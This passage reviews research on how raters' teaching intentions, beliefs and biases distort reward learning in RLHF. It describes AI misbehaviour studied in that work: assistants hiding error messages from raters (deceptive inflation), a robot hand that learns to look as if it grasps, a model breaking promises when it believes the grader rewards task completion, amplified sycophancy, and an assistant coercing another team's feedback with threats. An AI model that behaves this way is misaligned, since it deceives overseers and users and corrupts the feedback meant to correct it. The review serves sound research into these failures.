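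Training raters significantly changed their pairwise comparisons (p < 0.01) in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Researchers taught some people to judge short stretches of behaviour in a grid world, a simple game played on squares, by the total reward collected. They taught others to judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Reward models fitted to the regret group's comparisons led to near-optimal play more often than those fitted to an untrained group's, but models fitted to the total-reward group's comparisons led to comparatively poor play. These raters were following instructions and had no stake in the AI, so the experiment shows that training can change comparisons, but not that raters change them on purpose.

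Outside the laboratory, people can also respond by withholding data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) point out that creators may restrict access to their works or change what they create.

No published experiment seems to have repeated the design of Treiman, Ho and Kool with comparisons of chatbot responses. A researcher could show everyone the same pairs, tell a random half that their choices will train a chatbot for other people, and tell the rest nothing about training. The difference in log-odds between the two groups on each pair would estimate T. Some pairs would need to include a response that is pleasant but would be a bad policy, such as flattery or reassuring but incomplete medical advice. Participants would also need to be new to training AI, because people who have done it before may choose as if they were training one even in the control group.

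## Raters who teach the system or guess what it can do

The ultimatum-game players who turned down money in order to train an AI had to guess how it would learn. People have to guess this even when they and the machine want the same outcome. Someone who is teaching acts differently from someone who is just pursuing a goal, and someone who judges a learner's behaviour has to guess what the learner can do. A reward model that ignores either fact can be wrong even when the feedback is honest.

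### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns about it by watching the person act. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching. In the cooperative game, the person may get more total reward by giving up some now to show the robot what they want.

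In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each item is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

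By the same calculation, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. The example shows that even when a robot expects expert behaviour, behaving like an expert is not always the best way to teach it. The benefit is small here because most people have a clear preference, which they already show by making two staples or two paperclips. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total reward from 69 to 69.27.

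Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from one demonstrated route. A program demonstrating as an expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while a program demonstrating as a teacher visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better after seeing the teaching routes, even though it interpreted every route as coming from an expert.

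### Four pairings of person and robot

A robot might do better still if it knew that the person was teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games. In the solutions to larger problems, the person teaches, the robot interprets their actions as teaching, and the person gets more of what they want.

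*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A literal person pursues the goal directly, and a literal robot assumes that people do this. A teaching person chooses actions to inform a literal robot about the goal, and a teaching-aware robot assumes that people teach.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether it may cross the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is also allowed, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

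Suppose the robot sees someone take the pavement, and grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden before that. A literal robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3, because a literal person might have taken the pavement anyway. A teaching-aware robot puts it at zero. Suppose crossing the grass earns 3 if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, while keeping to the pavement earns nothing. The literal robot then expects to earn 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 by crossing, so it crosses. If the person was teaching, they took the pavement to show that the grass is forbidden, and the literal robot loses 1 by crossing it.

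| Person | Robot | Robot's reward if grass is allowed | Robot's reward if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching-aware | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Teaching-aware | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings rank in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. They define a teaching-aware robot as the best partner for a teaching person, so the first pairing does at least as well as the second. They define teaching so that it never makes a person do worse with a literal robot, so the second does at least as well as the third. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the third does at least as well as the fourth.

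They conclude that the literal robot is safer when the designer doesn't know which kind of person it will meet. That is true of the worst case, in which the literal robot earns 1 and the teaching-aware robot earns 0.75. But the designer chooses only the robot, and the proof does not show which robot will do better on average. In the example, a literal robot loses 0.5 by misunderstanding a teacher, while a teaching-aware robot loses 0.25 by misunderstanding a literal person. The teaching-aware robot therefore has the higher average reward if more than a third of people teach.

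### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Human data supported the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people steered through grids to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. People in the literal condition earned points only for their own route. Those in the teaching condition knew that another person would watch their route and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own as a bonus. Many of these teachers visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

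The robot had to identify the right reward function out of the eight. It was significantly less accurate when it interpreted literal people as teachers than when it interpreted teachers literally. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the teaching-aware robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching-aware robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the assumed model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

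Part of the reason is that not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people in that condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But that was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

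A more realistic model, in which people mix literal and teaching actions, predicted the demonstrations far better, but a robot that used it inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show with a numerical example that a better model of behaviour can even make inference worse. Their numbers fit a group of nine people, three of whom want tea and six coffee. One tea drinker and two coffee drinkers give an ambiguous signal, and the other six give a clear one.

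One model correctly assumes that a third of each group gives an ambiguous signal. A second wrongly assumes that two thirds of the coffee drinkers do, and gives the observed signals only a quarter of the probability that the first does. If the robot believes that tea and coffee are equally popular, then after an ambiguous signal the first model puts the chance of coffee at 50%, while the second puts it at 67%, which is the true share. The second model gives the nine people's actual preferences a combined probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the first. (The published proof has a wrong exponent in the second model's figure, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.) The second model does better because its mistake about behaviour offsets the robot's mistake about how popular each drink is, so correcting only one of the two mistakes can increase the total error.

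### A short road beside a cliff

Experiments in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) showed that people's numerical feedback also depended on the agent's current behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a common pattern in which trainers praise a correct action less as the agent masters it.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each of the first ten correct turns and nothing for the next ninety. A learner that treats praise as a fixed reward would value the turn at its average, 0.1, and might abandon it for a worse action that once earned 0.3. The 2017 COACH algorithm interprets feedback as a judgement of whether an action improves on the agent's current behaviour, so the agent does not devalue a turn it has mastered when the trainer stops praising it.

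A rater's choice can also depend on a guess about what the agent will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. A rater watches one clip of each road, and the car drives safely in both. A rater who thinks the car can repeat the drive perfectly has reason to prefer the short road. One who thinks the car clumsy may prefer the long road, because a trained car that imitates the cliff drive imperfectly could go over the edge. Both raters want the car to arrive quickly and intact, so their choices differ only because of their beliefs about what the car can do.

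Dandekar and colleagues add those beliefs to the logistic rule. The rater scores each action by how much better or worse it leaves the agent than its usual behaviour would, assuming that the agent then acts as the rater expects. If S is the total score of a clip and α sets how consistently the rater follows the scores, then

log-odds of choosing A over B = α × (S(A) − S(B))

Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the risky road is worth 1 if the car later succeeds and −1 if it fails. A rater who expects failure 10% of the time values the risky road at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and with α = 1 chooses it 69% of the time. If the trained car will actually fail 70% of the time, the risky road is worth −0.4, and a rater who knew this would choose it 40% of the time. The reward learned from the first rater's choices is 0.8 higher for the risky road than for the safe one, even though the car will usually fail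 on the risky road.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs about the agent as those that lead raters to give the labels that produce the best policy obtainable from a fixed set of comparisons. If the agent can represent any policy and comparisons are unlimited and noiseless, raters should assume the agent is perfect. Otherwise, they should usually allow for its limits.

A theorem bounds the cost of a wrong belief. Suppose that a rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, and that training produces a policy that obeys every comparison. Then

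value of the learned policy ≥ value of the best obtainable policy − δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to one now. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The theorem covers single-step clips, raters who never choose the option they score lower, and agents that store a separate choice for each situation. Its proof also treats the values in the ideal belief as those of the resulting policy, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

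When a rater makes several errors, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest one into the same formula. This understates the possible loss when the errors concern two actions in the same situation. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.2, and the rater undervalues the first by 0.5 and overvalues the second by 0.5. The rater then values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.7, and so prefers the worse action. Each such choice loses 0.8, which is more than either error.

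### Simulated slips on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of raters' wrong beliefs about an agent's ability on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliffs worth −200. The trained agent made random moves with a fixed probability, which represented any limit on its ability. Simulated raters compared clips based on an assumed value of that probability, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

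| Random moves that the rater expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that made 10% random moves, raters who expected perfection did better than raters who were right. Wrongly expecting a clumsy agent did more harm than wrongly expecting a perfect one. The first mistake worsened the perfect agent's result by between 4.4 and 6.2, while the second worsened the results of the two clumsiest agents by only 0.4 and 1.1. A developer who had to guess in this grid would do well to let raters assume that the agent was perfect. A smaller error did not always do less harm, since the clumsiest agent did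 worse with raters who expected 10% random moves than with raters who expected none.

### Showing raters what the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for a study of simulated driving to test whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. One group first watched a car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, and the other showed more cautious driving.

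After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the good driving).

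The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, without changing what they thought of this car. The researchers asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as more worried about the car's safety. This is evidence that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but a group that watched a different car crash would have tested the other explanation directly. The attention checks removed 44% of participants after they had seen the videos, so the videos may also have affected who stayed in the sample.

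The proposed correction is to tell raters about the agent's known limits, or to show them clips of its current behaviour between rounds of training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend choosing representative clips, because a developer who hid the failures could use the same method to manipulate the ratings. So far they have shown only that a video can change preferences. They did not train a policy on the participants' answers, and neither video represented the real ability of an agent under training. Clips from an early, clumsy stage could also make raters too cautious about an agent that will soon improve, which was the harmful mistake in the grid.

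A developer can instead train raters to judge in the way that the reward model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people who learned to judge clips by total reward kept doing so in a new game with different rules (p < 0.01), but people who learned to judge by regret did not. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Regret measures the distance from the best possible decisions, so training raters to use it also teaches them to assume a perfect agent, which is wrong when the agent makes mistakes.

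### Refusing what one enjoys

A music or video service learns from what its users play, so they teach it even if they don't mean to. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead users must look to teach it what they really want. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue. The algorithm infers the user's type from these choices and recommends whatever will hold the user longest.

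Take someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. The calm music is worth r(b) to them each time and the singer r(a), which is lower, but they listen to the singer for longer. If many other users want the singer, the algorithm plays the singer by default. The user can refuse, get nothing this time and receive calm music from then on, or accept the singer every time. If γ is the weight that the user puts on the next interaction relative to the current one, refusing is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ) and accepting is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ exceeds r(a)/r(b), which is the same as

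1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The left side is the user's horizon, roughly the number of interactions they take into account. If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.8, the user must look more than 5 interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 0.95, that rises to more than 20. Shirali calls this threshold the burden of alignment. Users who want calm music don't face this burden if there are enough of them, because serving them by default then favors the algorithm's objective.

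Either choice would mislead an analyst who assumes that users play what they prefer. A short-sighted user who prefers calm music always plays the singer, just as a devoted fan would. A far-sighted user never does, and so seems to dislike a singer they value at 0.8.

A button that signals disinterest at a small cost to the user lowers the threshold. With a cost of c, and with ρ for the time that calm music holds the user divided by the time that the singer does, it becomes

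(r(b) − ρ × r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

Suppose c is 0.1 and the user listens to calm music for 8 minutes and the singer for 10, so that ρ is 0.8. The threshold then falls from 5 to 2.3. The user no longer has to refuse the singer every time, because the algorithm has already learned from the click what they want. But if they listen to the singer for 40 minutes, ρ is 0.2 and the threshold falls only to 4.7, so the button helps less when the singer is more tempting.

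These results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that there are only two kinds of item. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots that charge by use. An engineer who wants a quick answer has to steer such a chatbot away from long conversations, while a student may be happy with them.

### When a richer model of the rater makes things worse

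A developer could try to model who is teaching, what raters believe and how far ahead they look. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support doing so, because wrongly treating people's irrationality as ordinary noise harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because they overlook a larger one further away. A robot that assumes ordinary noise will conclude that the larger reward is worth little.

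But a stronger assumption about the rater can also produce conclusions that the data alone don't support. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying out genres. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn to pick good films by copying the viewer's latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much better one genre is than another, however long the observer watches. If the observer instead assumes that the viewer follows the logistic rule with steadily improving estimates, the observer can recover those differences, but the results are only as reliable as the assumption.

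How much harm a slightly wrong model can do depends on how choices respond to rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction places the person's oddities exactly on the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also prove a reassuring result for cases where the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c. The average squared error in those parameters is then at most

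(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's. For a choice between two responses whose log-odds stay between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. If a wish to teach raises the share choosing A from 50% to 57%, D is about 0.01 and the error in the reward gap can be at most about 0.43. The actual error is 0.28. In tests with simulated biases and with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

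Some wrong assumptions do more damage than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst option available and learns the opposite of what they want. The paper suggests erring in the ways that do less harm.

The same advice applies to correcting for teaching. Suppose a developer subtracts an estimate of T, the wish to teach, from raters' log-odds, using the 1.05 from the invented ultimatum-game figures. If the estimate is right, this removes the bias. If the raters were not teaching at all, it turns an even split into an apparent 26% preference. Subtracting the full estimate reduces the error only if the true T is more than half the estimate. Subtracting half the estimate leaves half the bias when the estimate is right, but it reduces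 the error whenever the true T is more than a quarter of the estimate.

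## When the system shapes the ratings it learns from

Bias in the ratings can start with the system as well as with the rater, because raters judge only what the system shows them. The policy produces responses, raters approve of some, the reward model learns which features went with approval, and training moves the policy towards those features. The next raters then see responses with more of them. Corrections for teaching assume that the bias starts with the rater rather than the system.

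Suppose that raters slightly favour a confident tone, and choose the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The fitted reward is then 0.2 higher for the confident answer. If 30% of the starting model's answers are confident and λ, the weight on the divergence penalty, is 1, a round of ideal training raises the share to 34%. If each round starts from the previous model, ten rounds multiply the odds of a confident answer by exp(2), or 7.4, and the share reaches 76%. The raters' taste has not changed, and the increase does not depend on any intent by the system.

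Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case from OpenAI in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and their approval trained the hand to look as if it were grasping.

A trained system can also come to act on beliefs about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares how versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning behave when each is given opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The late version broke an explicit promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version behaved almost the same under both beliefs. The failures in the rest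 of this section can occur without such beliefs.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see a log of an assistant's work but not everything that happened. In their first example, an assistant installs a driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is worth 1 less to the rater than an open one.

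A log that doesn't mention the second program has two possible explanations. The assistant may have stopped after the driver, or it may have failed and hidden the failure. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely, and half of all attempts succeed. The rater would then value such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Behaviour | True value | Value as the rater judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
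| Try the second program and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second program and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF would train the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because raters overestimate the assistant's policy more than they would the best policy. In this example, the assistant stops hiding errors only if the rater is at least five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

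A rater's suspicion can also cause a different problem. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the assistant should stop after the driver. But to a rater who is 90% sure that a silent assistant is hiding a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, while trying openly looks worth −2.5, its true value. Because the rater prefers a visible failure to silence, training produces an assistant that makes the attempt even though it fails nine times out of ten.

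Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In their other, more direct example, the first program is worth 1, and trying to install a second adds 5 if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. Half of all attempts succeed. By default, the log mentions the second program only if the installation fails. The assistant can choose a detailed log instead, but the rater finds it annoying, which subtracts 1 when the installation succeeds.

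| Behaviour | True value | Judged value if the rater thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Judged value if 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, with a quiet log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Try, with a detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the second program | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The assistant learns to write logs that nobody wants to read if the rater is distrustful, and to skip the work if the rater is trusting. It doesn't learn to attempt the work quietly at any level of trust, because skipping the work produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

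These failures follow from a short argument. For any policy,

judged value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If neither policy is best by both standards, replacing the best policy with the one that looks best raises the judged value and lowers the true value, so the left side rises. Raters must therefore overestimate the new policy more than the old one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same log. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to what they expect happened. The argument also covers direct preference optimisation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses the same gap between judged and true value to define how an agent can gain from evaluators who lack the time to check all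 its work.

The gap disappears if raters know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the assistant hid errors would treat every silent log as a failure, so hiding errors would appear to be worth 3, its true value. Real raters rarely know this much, and each round of training changes the policy they would need to understand.

### What the ratings leave open

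A developer who knows what raters believe could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. The log-odds of choosing one log over another would then equal the difference between the values the rater expects given each log. The developer would look for true values that explain the choices.

Several sets of values may explain the ratings equally well. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks these cases are equally likely, the developer can learn only their average value, 11, from the ratings. The true value of each case is 11, but values of 1 for a success without suppression and 21 for a success with it would produce the same ratings. A system trained on the second set of values would hide errors, even if the developer had modelled the rater correctly and collected unlimited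 data.

Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity in a theorem. Apart from adding a constant, the undetectable changes to the values are those that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log and that some assignment of rewards to individual steps could produce. In the example with quiet and detailed logs, no change meets both conditions, so the ratings determine the true values.

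They also tested the correction in simulations, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs and choice probabilities the learning system knew exactly. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings. The corrected version found the best policy in three and failed in the setting from the first table, where the ambiguity remains. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

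Another theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in what developers assume raters believe cause only small errors in the inferred values. If there is ambiguity, the correction can make behaviour worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the values that fit the ratings do worse than standard RLHF.

### Crediting the rating to what the rater believed

Few people can assign a probability to every sequence of events that might lie behind a log. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. They assume that

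true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

rating = sum over features of (strength the rater believes is present × weight)

The weights express what the rater cares about and are the same in both sums. One of their examples concerns four features of computer code. Suppose that validity has a weight of 3 and a vulnerability has a weight of −5. A rater who misses the vulnerability in a valid program rates it 3, although its true value is −2. An ordinary reward model would learn that vulnerable code is as good as safe code. A developer who knew that the rater had seen no vulnerability would attribute the 3 to validity alone.

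If raters never notice a vulnerability in any program, their ratings contain no information about its weight. Weights of −5 and +5 both fit the data, and +5 would train a system to write vulnerable code. If the developer adds just one program whose vulnerability the rater does notice, and the rater gives it −2, the weight must be −5. The developer can then correct the earlier rating from 3 to −2, even though the rater still hasn't found that program's flaw.

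According to the general theorem, the true values can be recovered if every combination of features that can occur can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations that raters believe they have seen. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much she likes four features. Three stories are enough if the developer already knows that the child's weight on scariness is exactly the opposite of her weight on moral lessons.

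Developers don't have a list of the features that raters use. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings still determine the right values with an approximate list if that list leaves no ambiguity and "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of true values and ratings that the true model allows. A larger, more flexible list is more likely to cover the true one, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose building the list from the internal representations of a large AI model, since earlier work had found that simple linear maps can extract features that people understand.

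All of this is theory, and it mostly assumes that raters report numerical values; an appendix covers pairwise choices. It also demands a lot of the developer, who must know both what a program contains and what the rater thinks it contains. A developer who could reliably detect the vulnerability the rater missed could point it out to them. Modelling raters' beliefs would be most useful where a system can represent a feature internally but nobody can yet show it to raters in a form they can check.

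There is also empirical evidence that a remedy is needed. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

### A slight preference for agreement

Raters can also reward the wrong response when they see all of it. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. In the notation used here, their central formula for a given prompt is

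change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(r/λ)) / average of exp(r/λ)

where r is the learned reward, Cov is the covariance, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. In words, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to receive more of the exponential weight that training gives to high rewards.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing responses earn 0.2 more reward than corrections. Ideal training raises the rate to 34% with λ = 1 and to 76% with λ = 0.1. The second increase is as large as the one from ten rounds in the earlier example. With λ = 0.1, a starting rate of 1% rises to 7%. That is a large relative increase but affects few answers, so training does less damage when the starting model reliably states the facts.

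A developer who checks only the average reward of each kind of response can wrongly predict which kind strong training will make more common. Suppose that every correction earns 0, while 90% of agreeing responses earn −0.2 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, earn 1. Agreement earns −0.08 on average, and gentle training with λ = 10 makes it slightly rarer. But strong training with λ = 0.1 raises the rate of agreement from 30% to over 99%, because the agreeing responses that earn 1 become far more common.

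Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction can show a preference for agreement. If Bradley-Terry fits the raters' choices, the average log-odds of choosing agreement in those pairs has the same sign as the difference in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections. That average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine equally common pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds is −0.09, because the strong preference for the correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for agreement in the other nine.

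A related theorem covers reward models that fit imperfectly. If all choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees that the reward favours agreement. The 0.2 in the example would be slightly too small for this guarantee, but the reward might still favour agreement.

The theorems describe ideal training, so the researchers also measured real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsements higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking whether the model was sure.

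To test amplification directly, they sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction. However, the experiments recruited no raters, and a model instructed to endorse a mistake may produce responses it would seldom write otherwise. The 30% to 40% is a share of test prompts, not an estimate of how often ordinary users would meet a sycophantic answer.

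### A penalty that only stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the one that standard RLHF would produce, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that the penalty that produces it is

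λ × ln(average exp(r/λ) for agreeing responses / average exp(r/λ) for corrections)

or zero if this is negative. When every agreeing response earns 0.2 more than every correction, the penalty is simply 0.2. The rate of agreement then stays at 30%, and training still improves the answers in other ways.

The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there. It also leaves the ranking among agreeing responses unchanged. In the example with a charming minority, a penalty of about 0.77 brings agreement back to 30%, but nearly all the agreeing answers would now be charming. Users might see flattery as often as before and find it more persuasive.

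Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty for all prompts takes less computation, but guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average. Either version needs a detector that recognises both a false belief and an endorsement of it. Users often imply beliefs instead of stating them, and strong training may produce endorsements that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting among sampled responses.

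### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user. They might also share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person always holds the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

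The choice of raters could have a large effect on training. In an invented example, people who hold a false belief choose the response that agrees with it 70% of the time, and others choose it 45% of the time. If a fifth of independent raters hold the belief, raters choose agreement 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50% of the time, and the fitted reward gap is zero. If the raters are instead the people who wrote the prompts, and all of them hold the belief, they choose agreement 70% of the time and the gap is 0.85. With λ = 0.1, ideal training would then multiply the odds of agreement by almost 5,000.

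To test the conjecture, a researcher could collect prompts that contain mistakes and have their authors and randomly chosen strangers compare the same responses. The difference in log-odds between the two groups on mixed pairs would measure the effect of authorship. Part of that difference might arise because authors know better what they meant to ask, so the researcher would also need prompts without mistakes for comparison.

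The conjecture matters because a chatbot's users usually rate answers to their own questions, while hired raters often rate answers to someone else's. Independent raters would remove the bias that comes from a user's stake in being right, but they would still share common misconceptions and a general liking for supportive answers.

### One assistant's gain from another's feedback

With several learning systems, one system may gain by influencing the feedback that another learns from. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with a hypothetical game about vaccines. Two teams each consist of a person and an AI assistant. A person who puts a weight of θ on the first type of vaccine values the total output of both teams at

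θ × (vaccines of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (vaccines of type 2)

Each person says which type of vaccine they prefer. Each assistant, which doesn't know θ, then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One team's assistant can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The person on the other team does best to give in and state a false preference, so their own assistant learns the wrong goal.

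Suppose the threatening team's person has a θ of 0.53 and the threatened person has a θ of 0.48.

| What happens | Total output | Value to the threatening team | Value to the threatened team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people answer honestly, and each assistant makes 90 of the stated type | 90 and 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The threat works, and both assistants make type 1 | 180 and 0 | 95.4 | 86.4 |
| Both people answer honestly, and both assistants make 50 of each type | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |

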